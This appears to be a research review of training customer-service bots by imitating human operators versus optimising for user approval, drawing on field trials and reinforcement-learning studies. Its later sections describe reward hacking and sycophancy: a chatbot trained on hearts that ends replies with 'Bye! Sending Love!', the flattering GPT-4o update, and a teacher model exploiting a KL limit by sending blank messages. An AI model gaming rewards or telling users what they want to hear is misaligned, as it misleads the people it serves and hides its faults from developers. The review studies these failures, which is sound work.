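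Driving allows an unusually direct test of copying, because researchers can record how people drive and then let them ride in a car that drives the same way. Designers of autonomous cars have often assumed that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a simulator.

The students first drove a route of almost ten miles, with lane changes, turns and traffic lights. In a later session, they rode as passengers through parts of the same route in four driving styles: their own, another student's, a deliberately aggressive one and a deliberately defensive one. They did not know whose style was whose. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out small wobbles in the steering so that nobody would recognise their own recording. They measured how defensive each style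 was using factors such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at intersections.

Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. Taken separately, two of the four test tasks showed a significant difference: a lane change in heavier traffic and a left turn at a traffic light. In another task, where a slow car ahead forced a lane change, many students had left so much room themselves that they preferred a slightly less cautious style.

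The students also misjudged how they drove. In each task, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but about half or more failed to identify which style was actually closest. The style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, but the style they believed was theirs correlated at only 0.40 with their real one. One student complained that a car had left more room than they would have, although it was repeating what they had done.

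This is a problem for learning preferences from demonstrations. Basu and colleagues point out that people can easily show how they drive but may be unable to show how they want to be driven. They relate the preference for caution to an older finding that people choose lower speeds when somebody else is in control. Similarly, an airline's operators may give brisk answers at work but want more patience when their own flight is cancelled. The airline could learn more about how they want to be treated by asking them to play the passenger.

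The study was small, most of the students were under 25, and the simulator didn't move, so the passengers couldn't feel hard braking. They also chose from only four styles, so their ideal style may not have been among them. The finding that preferences change with the situation is probably more useful to a designer than any single ideal level of caution.

### Where resemblance is a poor target

The driving study most clearly weakens the assumption that behaviour will seem natural if it resembles a person's. The car reproduced the person's driving almost exactly, but the style that suited them as a driver did not suit them as a passenger. The writing assistant had a similar fault, since habits that people accept from a colleague felt intrusive in a tool. These studies did not test whether a trained policy can resemble its operator, because the researchers recorded or designed the behaviour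 themselves.

The assumption that naturalness increases satisfaction remains mostly untested. Participants in nearly all these studies were asked about human-likeness and liking, but not about whether the behaviour suited the occasion. Only Derner and colleagues asked about both naturalness and satisfaction. Their result shows that satisfaction can rise for reasons other than naturalness, but it doesn't show that a more natural agent would fail to satisfy users.

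The case against aiming for human-likeness is strongest for factual answers, editing and driving, and for complaints from angry customers whose problem the bot can't solve. It is weaker for telephone voices, where people still tend to prefer a human, and for sad customers, who may welcome some warmth. An airline could reasonably learn from its operators which questions to ask and which flights to offer, then choose the bot's voice, name and tone by testing them on passengers. The passengers would need to have real problems, because someone who has missed a flight home may judge a cheerful voice differently from someone paid to hear it say 14 words.

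## Field studies of calls and support chats

Several companies have tested AI in real conversations about matters such as a payroll problem, a faulty order or an overdue loan. Most of these trials compare AI with people, so they measure how well the AI does but not whether imitating people helped it. A trial of an online sales agent comes closer to testing this, because it compares a model trained on sellers' conversations with one without this training. Two other trials tested assistants that learned from support chats and suggested replies to human operators. The trials of automated support, job interviews and debt collection replaced a person with AI.

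### Suggestions learned from top operators

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an AI assistant at a large American company that sells business software. The company's operators, most of them in the Philippines, help small firms with payroll, logins and similar problems in chats of about 40 minutes. The assistant reads the chat and suggests replies, which the operator can send, edit or ignore.

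The assistant's supplier fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT on past chats, each labelled with whether the operator had solved the problem, how long the chat took, and whether the company considered that operator a top performer. Good operators have habits that are hard to write down, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis, and the supplier hoped the model would pick these up. Further training favoured replies that expressed empathy or pointed to the right technical document. The training therefore combined selective imitation with measures of success and a designer's view of how to treat customers. The researchers had no version trained without the top performers' chats for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much those chats contributed.

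The company introduced the assistant in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because the supplier could train only a few operators at a time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare operators who had just received it with others who were still waiting or never got it. They had data on 5,172 operators, of whom 1,636 used the assistant. Managers chose who went first, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would give, but several checks gave similar results.

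| Measure | Average before | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 |
| Share of problems solved | 82% | +1.3 points (could be chance) |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | −0.1 points |

(The satisfaction score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the operator minus the percentage who would not.)

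Customers' satisfaction hardly changed, although a program that scores the mood of a text from −1 to 1 rated their messages 0.18 points higher, or half a standard deviation. They also asked for a manager almost a quarter less often, down from about 6% of chats. An airline that inferred satisfaction from polite messages would have reported an improvement that its own survey didn't show. The satisfaction score was already high, so it may have had little room to rise, or customers may simply have been returning the operators' new courtesy.

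With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of operators solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing. The weaker operators also began to write more like the stronger ones. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means the same content. That is a fairly large change, since skilled operators' own messages from before and after they got the assistant had a similarity of only 0.67. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the topics of the chats may have changed too.

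Operators who had used the assistant for about three months handled chats faster than they had before they got it, even during outages, when it suggested nothing. The gain during outages appeared only among operators who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that people can learn from a model trained on their colleagues' chats.

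Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a randomised trial of a similar assistant at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a next step, using language models that Alibaba had trained on support chats and order details. The trial covered 5,940 operators with less than a year in the job, and about half of them had access to the assistant for four weeks in early 2024.

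Access to the assistant raised the average customer rating by 0.042 on a five-point scale, a small gain partly because operators used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. In chats where access led operators to use the suggestions, the estimated gain was 0.184. But customers came back about the same problem within three days just as often as before. The assistant helped operators reply faster and take more of a lead in the conversation, but Ni and colleagues point out that the company had not changed its rules about what operators could offer, such as refunds. Satisfaction can therefore rise while the underlying service stays the same, because passengers may give good ratings to a quick and courteous refusal.

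### When the best operators follow the machine

Both assistants seem to have made the best operators slightly worse. At the software company, the most skilled fifth solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. At Taobao, ratings rose by 0.81 points for the operators who had been rated lowest and fell by 0.28 points for those who had been rated highest. The top group's customers also came back more often with the same problem, by 0.9 percentage points.

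The software company's operators may have accepted adequate suggestions when they would once have worked out better replies. That explanation fits Taobao less well, because its top operators used the suggestions least, in 18% of chats compared with 39% for the bottom group. Ni and colleagues found that top operators with the assistant took longer to reply and spent more time in other customers' chats before returning to the first one. The researchers think the assistant disrupted a way of working that had served these operators well. Their estimate of the extra time away is imprecise, so this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

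If experts rely on suggestions, the next model will also have less to learn from. At the software company, operators followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the best operators increased their use as quickly as anyone else, even though the quality of their chats had fallen. The supplier uses the same operators' chats for further training. Suppose an airline changes its rules on travelling with a cello, and its best operator would once have found a way to make the new rules work for musicians. If that operator now sends the suggested reply instead, the airline never records the better answer, and the next model trains on the old model's words labelled as an expert's.

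Choosing chats with good outcomes wouldn't solve this problem, because an answer that no operator gave won't be in any of the chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility of paying experts for the examples they contribute. A manager told them that some contact centres already have skilled operators review suggestions and write better ones, which is much like the correction step in DAgger. An airline could also record which replies began as suggestions and leave those replies out of later training, or switch the assistant off for some of its best operators' chats.

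This is still a forecast. Operators who joined later, and so started with a newer version of the model, gained as much in their first month as earlier operators had. But the period was short and the company's products were fairly stable, so old answers stayed useful. An airline whose fares and rules change every season would probably notice the loss of new examples sooner.

### A sales agent trained on sellers' messages

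In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) describes a trial of the sales agent Javo, run by the company that makes it. The engineers first used behavioural cloning, training an open model, Qwen3-32B, to produce the seller's next message from the conversation so far. They then took 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in different conversations, and trained the model to prefer the message that came before progress, such as a booking, to the one that came before the customer stalled or left.

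A third set of examples covered statements that a seller may be able to make truthfully but the agent can't. These examples trained Javo not to offer discounts outside a site's policy or make claims missing from the site's catalogue, and to say it was an AI when asked.

From May to September 2026, the company ran a randomized experiment with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites, including shops, hotels and language schools. Visitors saw either no agent, Javo, or an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. The two agents had the same chat window, product search and instructions, and both introduced themselves as AI. Among visitors who wrote to an agent, the share who bought, booked or became a sales lead was 21.6% higher with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent.

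On 20 sites that also had human chat staff, 11.26% of the people who wrote to Javo did so, compared with 11.20% of those who wrote to the staff. Javo cost 1.8% as much per conversation as the staff. This comparison is less exact because visitors assigned to the staff saw each site's usual chat window, which may have attracted different people.

The advantage over GPT-5.2 is good evidence that specialised training can make a better seller. It's weaker evidence that imitating sellers helps, because the two agents started from different models and Javo's training rewarded progress as well as copying sellers. Tannenbaum planned to compare the finished agent with its untrained base model and with a version that had only copied sellers, but on sales benchmarks, not with real customers. The description of the training data also omits how many of the sellers were people.

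Customers can also buy something without being satisfied. Returns and complaints stayed within limits the company had set beforehand, which makes it less likely that Javo was badly misleading people. But a customer who gives in to a persistent seller and keeps the goods still counts as a success. An airline bot trained on the messages that preceded bookings might become very good at selling extra legroom but no better at helping passengers with cancelled flights.

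### Automated support at Taobao

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with customers' ratings of support that a machine mostly handled alone. The trial took place at Taobao in August 2024 with 647 operators. For about half of them, an agent based on a language model took over the most standardised chats, which made up less than 10% of the total. These operators supervised the agent's chats, could step in, and handled all other chats themselves. The agent and the operators followed the same written procedures, so the trial compares a machine with people and doesn't test whether copying operators helps.

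Chats became shorter and the share of customers who came back with the same problem changed little, but customers rated the automated chats substantially lower. When Taobao's earlier assistant suggested replies for the operator to send, average ratings rose, again with no change in repeat contacts. In both trials, satisfaction changed while the number of solved problems apparently stayed the same. The two systems handled different chats and were themselves different, so having a person in the conversation may not explain the whole difference in ratings. Also, only 17% of customers left a rating.

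Operators maintained the quality of service when the agent handed over a problem it couldn't solve, but did less well when it handed over a customer who was already frustrated. With frustrated customers, they sent fewer messages and were slower to look for information or propose a solution. Wang and colleagues argue that the handover came too late, and they found better results when operators stepped in on their own judgment before the customer became upset.

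The pay scheme may also have played a part. Operators earned a quality bonus on chats they handled themselves, but the company paid them only by volume for automated chats. An airline that asks operators to take over from a bot when passengers are angry should probably reward quality in those chats too.

The operators who worked with the agent gave more attention to the chats that needed a person, and those chats benefited. Across all chats, service became faster with no material change in quality. An airline that looked only at this overall result would miss that some passengers had been worse off with the machine.

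### Interviews that seemed less natural

People can find a machine less natural than a person without being less satisfied. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports this result from a trial at a recruitment company in the Philippines, where people were applying to become customer-service operators. The company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice agent called Anna AI, or a choice between the two.

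Anna AI used the recruiters' interview guide and was designed to mimic their questions and follow-ups. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision. Recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with the applicant's score on a standard test.

Applicants assigned to the AI received job offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. In a survey, only 15% of the company's recruiters predicted more offers after AI interviews, while 36% predicted fewer.

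In a survey after the interview, applicants in the two groups were almost equally willing to recommend the company and gave similar ratings for stress, comfort and the quality of feedback. Those interviewed by the AI rated the conversation as significantly less natural, but they were also less likely to report gender discrimination (3.3% compared with 6.0%). Applicants may reasonably care more about being treated fairly than about how natural the conversation feels.

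These ratings are probably somewhat too favorable to the AI. Only 14% of the applicants invited to the survey completed it, and people who had given up on the interview may have been less likely to answer. About 5% ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems. Among applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI. However, if they didn't decide in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and then asked which they wanted. This may have made the AI the easier choice.

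The trial raises a doubt about copying people closely. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute much of the AI's advantage to "adaptive standardization". Recruiters differ in how they carry out the same interview, which makes applicants harder to compare. The AI adjusted its follow-up questions to each applicant but varied less in other ways. A faithful copy of all the recruiters would have reproduced their inconsistency. Similarly, an airline may want its bot to ask about connecting flights every time, even though its operators sometimes forget.

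### Promises to a debt collector

A machine did much worse when it had to persuade people to do something they didn't want to do. Choi, Huang and colleagues studied calls from a Chinese online lender to borrowers who had missed a payment in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025). The lender's AI caller could understand speech, but its voice was easy to recognise as a machine's. It sorted borrowers' answers into seven broad kinds and replied from scripts. For example, it asked for payment within two hours but would agree to the end of the day if the borrower wanted longer. Human callers also had templates but could depart from them. The study therefore compares human callers with a machine that did little to imitate them.

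The lender's rules left nearly all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less with the AI permanently, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day after the due date. Borrowers just below the limit were much like those just above it, so a difference in repayment between them is probably due to the caller. The AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount after about a month, and still about 5 points less after a year.

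The second test was a randomised trial with larger debts. The AI called half of the borrowers for the first four days of collection before people took over, and people called the other half from the start. By the fifth day after the due date, the AI was 12 points behind. Once people took over, the gap fell to 2 points by the tenth day but never quite closed. A year later, the borrowers the AI had called first had repaid about 1% less of the original late payment. They were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of the next 12 monthly payments.

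Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. Human and AI callers both tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. In the first call a borrower answered, the AI got a promise 21 percentage points less often than human callers did. Borrowers also kept fewer of their promises to the AI. By the end of the same day, those who had promised a person were 20 points more likely to have paid than those who had promised the AI, although a promise to a person gave them until the end of the next day.

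In this account, people feel less obligated to a machine and less embarrassed about breaking a promise to one. The evidence is consistent with this but can't prove it, because borrowers chose whether to promise. Those who made a promise to the AI may already have been less reliable, or may just have wanted to end the call.

The researchers tested some other explanations for the gap. Human callers rang more often, but on the first day the AI trailed by 8.8 points, and the longer wait between its calls accounted for only about 1.7 of them. Human callers also rang borrowers' relatives and colleagues more often to increase the pressure. After the lender stopped all such calls in the first few days, the AI still collected 9.4 points less than human callers by the fourth day.

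A more ordinary explanation is that the AI wasn't very good at conversation. Its answered calls averaged 28 seconds, 19 seconds less than those made by people, which suggests it struggled with anything complicated. The study's data run from 2021 to 2023, and current voice agents can talk much more flexibly. An AI that converses better would probably close part of the gap, but not any part that exists because borrowers feel no obligation to a machine. Upgrades to the AI during the study helped it collect more in the first few days but showed no sign of reducing the lasting damage.

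The most surprising result is that a few calls from a machine did damage that lasted a year. When the first human caller was inexperienced, or first rang at the weekend, the early loss mostly disappeared within days. But those losses were only 1 or 2 points, so they don't show whether a person as ineffective as the AI would have done as much harm.

Nobody asked these borrowers how satisfied they were. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) reports a separate experiment with 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Participants considered human contact fairer than contact with AI and more likely to make them cooperate in return, but they felt more stigma when dealing with a person. They trusted people and AI about equally. An airline should therefore probably have a person ask for volunteers to give up their seats, though a passenger who overslept and missed a flight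 might rather explain that to a machine.

### Telling customers that the caller is a machine

The borrowers in China could hear that they were talking to a machine. In an older experiment, published in 2019, Luo and colleagues used a more convincing bot to offer customers a loan renewal. According to Tannenbaum's summary, when customers didn't know it was a bot, it sold as many renewals as proficient human workers and four times as many as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed at the start that it was a bot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. According to Choi and colleagues, customers also rated the bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic after an early disclosure.

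The bot was equally capable whether or not it disclosed that it was a machine, so most of its success depended on what customers believed. The undisclosed bot sold more because customers didn't realise it was a machine. Its sales are therefore not evidence that human-like speech serves customers well, or that these customers would have been satisfied had they known.

Disclosure looks less harmful in the more recent trials. Javo introduced itself as an AI and did about as well as human sales staff. Anna AI also introduced itself as an AI, and applicants were not noticeably less willing to recommend the company. People may have become more used to talking to machines since 2019. The situations also differed, since the older bot was trying to sell a loan, while the shoppers had come to the websites themselves and the applicants wanted a job.

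None of these newer trials randomly varied whether customers knew they were talking to a machine, so they can't show how much disclosure still hurts results. Javo might have sold even more by pretending to be a person. An airline in the European Union couldn't test this by leaving half its passengers uninformed, since the law generally requires it to tell them all. It could still test when and how to tell them, and whether passengers who hear "I'm an automated assistant, and I can rebook you now" mind that the assistant is automated.

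## Training on users' approval instead

An airline that wants satisfied passengers could train its bot on their approval, instead of training it to copy operators and hoping that satisfaction follows. Passengers leave star ratings, press thumbs-up buttons and write "thanks, that's great". A reward model can learn to predict any of these, and reinforcement learning can then train the bot to get more of them, without requiring it to resemble anyone. But approval would have to remain a good measure of service even after the bot had been trained heavily to get it.

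### When a reasonable measure stops working

Reward hacking means scoring highly on a measure without having the quality it stands for. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define it precisely relative to a base policy, which for the airline could be a copy of its operators. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true goal in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy.

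One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Training those cars to maximise average speed makes journeys take longer overall. Speed had looked like a sensible reward because, when people drive normally, journeys take less time at higher average speeds. By the same definition, the airline's bot would be hacking its reward if ratings rose while passengers got worse help than they would have from a bot that simply copied the operators.

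In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's AI chatbot on real users' approval, measured by the heart emojis people can attach to its replies. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and checked it against ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been trained to earn them. The reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users sent hearts. They then trained new versions on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test, a small weight on predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

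Users did send more hearts, but helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell with either weight. The chatbot also became noticeably bubblier. People often send a heart to end a conversation warmly, and with too much weight on hearts the model began closing its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to mark down justified refusals, because few people send a heart to a refusal. A reward like this would discourage an airline's bot from telling a passenger that a ticket is non-refundable, even when it has to.

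Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who sent more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This link is weak evidence that hearts measure satisfaction, because people who like chatbots may both send more hearts and come back more often, whatever the quality of the replies.

### Signals that users don't mean to give

Since few people press feedback buttons, designers have looked for signs of approval in what users write. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, measured 30 candidate signals in about 46,000 exchanges between people and chatbots. Only some of the signals, which included laughter, positive sentiment and similarity between the user's words and the chatbot's, were stronger for replies that users had voted for. Conversation length was not one of them, although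 earlier researchers had treated it as a sign of engagement. In a support chat, length is probably even less useful, since a passenger may keep writing because the bot hasn't solved the problem.

The researchers trained new chatbots on the signals that had passed this check, and 80 people talked to the results.

| Chatbot | Signs of enjoyment | Users' votes | Total rating (5 to 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
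| Imitation only | −0.04 | 0.27 | 16.0 |
| Reward with KL penalty, version 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 12.2 |
| Reward with KL penalty, version 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 11.3 |
| Reward without KL penalty | 0.01 | −0.16 | 8.7 |

(The first two columns give standard deviations above or below the average. The total adds five ratings, for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy.)

The chatbots with the KL penalty drew more signs of enjoyment than the imitation model they started from, but users voted for them less and rated them lower. If those ratings are the true goal, this is reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. The signs of enjoyment had matched users' votes in the original conversations but stopped matching them once the chatbots trained on those signs.

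Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small amount of data led the chatbots to repeat a narrow range of successful phrases. In a further test, they trained each chatbot on a single reward. The chatbot with the highest total rating, 15.5, was rewarded only for not repeating itself, which isn't a sign of user approval. Larger models trained on more data might do better, but an airline can't assume that a signal that matches satisfaction in its existing logs will still match it after training.

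### Sycophancy

Suppose a passenger tells the bot that 40 minutes is plenty of time to change planes, when the airport requires an hour. If the bot agrees, the passenger will probably rate it higher than if it objects, but will miss the second flight when they travel a week later. This is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and it is the form of reward hacking to expect when the reward is approval.

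Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace sycophancy to the people who judge replies. If they tend to favour replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to favour agreement too, and training on that reward makes agreement more common, even with a KL penalty. Suppose operators agree with mistaken passengers 20% of the time and correct them 80% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher. With the penalty's weight β at 1, the best policy agrees 40% of the time. With β at 0.25, it agrees 93% of the time. If operators agree only 1% of the time, these figures fall to 3% and 36%, which are still above the operators' own rate.

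A reward model that scores correction higher on average can still make a policy more sycophantic. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine out of ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 3. Agreement averages only 0.3. Gentle training, with β at 2, reduces agreement from 20% to 17%. Harder training, with β at 0.5, raises it to 58% because the policy concentrates on the charming replies. An airline that tested its bot after gentle training would find less sycophancy and might wrongly conclude that it was safe to train harder on the same reward.

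In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement with false beliefs, and that this predicted which way the models' behaviour would shift. They propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to stop sycophancy rising above its level in the base policy. But somebody still has to recognise when the user's belief is false. The correction also leaves in place any flattery the bot learned from the operators.

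### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy involved ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the company published no experiment that removed only the ratings from the update, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

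Before release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users apparently did like the new version in a short trial, so the company did not simply misread them. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The change is sensible, but data on long-term satisfaction is harder to collect, and when a reward arrives weeks later, it is difficult to tell which reply led to it.

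### Is satisfaction itself the right target?

Sycophancy can satisfy people even after they have tried the alternatives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with three versions of the same AI model. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The researchers didn't label the styles. Asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one.

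People who picked the sycophantic version tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who picked the other versions to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A designer who asked only which version people preferred would have chosen the sycophantic one and learned little about which gave the best advice.

Another of their studies followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them talked regularly with one of the three versions about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Those with the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the neutral version. But they reported being less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent about as much time with others as before. Ibrahim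 and colleagues suggest that the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends and family.

The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. They had also picked topics where uncritical support was likely to do harm. Still, people in the study rated the AI more highly while becoming less satisfied with something that matters more. A rating at the end of each conversation would have recorded only the improvement. An airline's bot is unlikely to affect anyone's friendships, but it could easily leave passengers happy with a chat that they regret once they reach the airport.

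Satisfaction also depends on things the agent doesn't control. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people chose whether to talk about an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People rated the AI above the human listeners only if they had chosen the AI, with one small exception: those who had wanted a human but got the AI were also somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human. By an automated measure, the AI was equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so much the same behaviour earned different ratings. Passengers who opted for a bot could likewise rate it higher than passengers who had no choice would.

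Using an AI can also change what people want. In another study by Shi and colleagues, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers asked them before and after whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
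|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Not personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Researchers assigned the topics at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift, although many who enrolled did not complete the study or failed its requirements. The answers also describe only what people said they would do, and nobody tracked whom they later confided in. A shift towards AI need not be a mistake, since some participants may have found it more helpful than they expected. But it makes approval an awkward target, because an agent trained on people's preferences can get the same improvement in its score by serving them well or by changing what they prefer.

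### Faults of copies and faults of optimisers

A bot that imitates operators well does only what they do, including their faults, but an airline can find many of those faults before launch by reading its own chats. A bot that lacks the operators' information can still make mistakes they never would, such as guessing where a suitcase is, but ordinary cloning doesn't reward it for making them more often.

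A system trained to maximise a reward can behave in ways human operators don't, which is how the tower-building agents surpassed the average player. But it can learn to exploit errors in the reward as readily as it learns better ways to serve people, and further training on the same reward can make the resulting faults worse. The score keeps rising meanwhile, so developers can't rely on it to detect the problem. No operator has ever signed off with "Bye! Sending Love!" after every answer, so an airline that checked its bot only for its operators' known faults wouldn't look for that habit.

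Sycophancy fits this contrast only partly. Operators sometimes agree with passengers who are wrong, so a sycophantic bot may never write a sentence that a person wouldn't. But training on approval turns this occasional lapse into the normal reply. Evaluators could therefore detect the problem by counting how often the bot contradicts passengers, but not by judging whether an operator might have sent each reply.

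Imitation can also lead to reward hacking, as it did when simulated users were trained against a frozen discriminator. An airline that trains its bot to maximise a human-likeness score should expect the same kind of problem as one that trains its bot to maximise star ratings.

### Can a KL penalty combine the two?

A KL penalty lets the bot pursue approval but lowers its reward when it strays from a copy of the operators. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't fix the reward. Han and colleagues used such a penalty and still got the affectionate goodbyes. In the example of the 40-minute connection, agreement rose to 93% even with a penalty.

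Cohen and colleagues describe a deeper problem. The penalty measures the bot's distance from a model of the operators, and in an unfamiliar situation that model should give some probability to most behaviour, even behaviour that no operator would show. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 in 22,000 to a chat in which the operator sends only blank messages. A bot that always behaves this way gets a total penalty of only ln 22,000, or about 10. If no real operator would ever do this, the bot's true distance from the operators is infinite.

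Their argument has four steps:

1. An imitator that doesn't know how people would act in a new situation must give some probability to actions they would never take.
2. Reinforcement learning can seize on that probability and amplify it.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them.
4. A careful imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

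They prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. Once something simple happens for the first time, which for an airline could be the first chat after it changes its name, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward at a modest total penalty, however well the recorded people behaved. The penalty depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the new event. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and that number falls extremely slowly.

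They also ran an experiment in which a language model, Mixtral, played both a student and a teacher. Reinforcement learning trained the teacher to get replies with positive sentiment from the student, and the researchers limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model over a whole conversation. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to send blank messages. The student replied with blank messages, which the sentiment program scored as neutral, or 0.5 out of 1. The first few blank messages accounted for much of the allowed divergence. After that, the original model was also likely to produce more blank messages, so continuing added almost nothing to the divergence.

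With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less often, but still far more than a real teacher would be. Another language model, asked which of two conversations had the better teacher, chose the original over the trained one 85% of the time at the lower limit and 89% at the higher. Making conversations longer under the same total limit did not weaken the effect, and at the higher limit blank messages became more frequent. A small average penalty per word may therefore be falsely reassuring, because the bot can incur a penalty once for switching into a bad habit and then little more for continuing it.

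No computer could run the idealised imitator, and the experiment did not test the third step, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score. A designer could also easily fix this reward by giving silence a score of zero. The experiment is good evidence that a KL limit can permit behaviour no person would show, but not that current support bots are about to do anything dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues sum up the ordinary penalty as "don't do anything I wouldn't do", and would replace it with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their proposed imitator considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, a system that stays close to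 this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. An airline has operators who could answer these requests for help, but nobody has found a practical way to build the imitator.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that any such limit fails once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another doubted that rewards extend to new situations any better than a sense of normal behaviour does. The first reader replied that people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they couldn't have worked out how to achieve them. This is a good argument for rewarding results anyone can check, such as whether the passenger got home, and a weaker one for rewarding approval, which is easy to record but may not mean the bot helped.

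Laidlaw and colleagues prove that staying close to a base policy can guarantee an improvement on the true goal if the proxy correlates well enough with that goal under the base policy. They recommend replacing the usual penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, applied to the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions. This penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. For example, always taking an action that the base policy takes once in 22,000 times gives a penalty of about 22,000 instead of 10. The new penalty worked better than the usual one in their tests, which included traffic control and language model training, but it still depends on having a base policy that represents people accurately.

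Later work has moved towards repairing or protecting the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores where it may be wrong. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic model did better without it, apparently because the penalty ruled out some good policies.

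In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that some recent language models are trained without the KL penalty when a program can check the answers, but that this is risky when the reward comes from a learned model. They argue that reward errors often appear as sharp peaks, where a slight change in the policy greatly changes the score. Their method steers training towards flatter regions and beat a KL penalty in their experiments with human preferences and mathematics problems.

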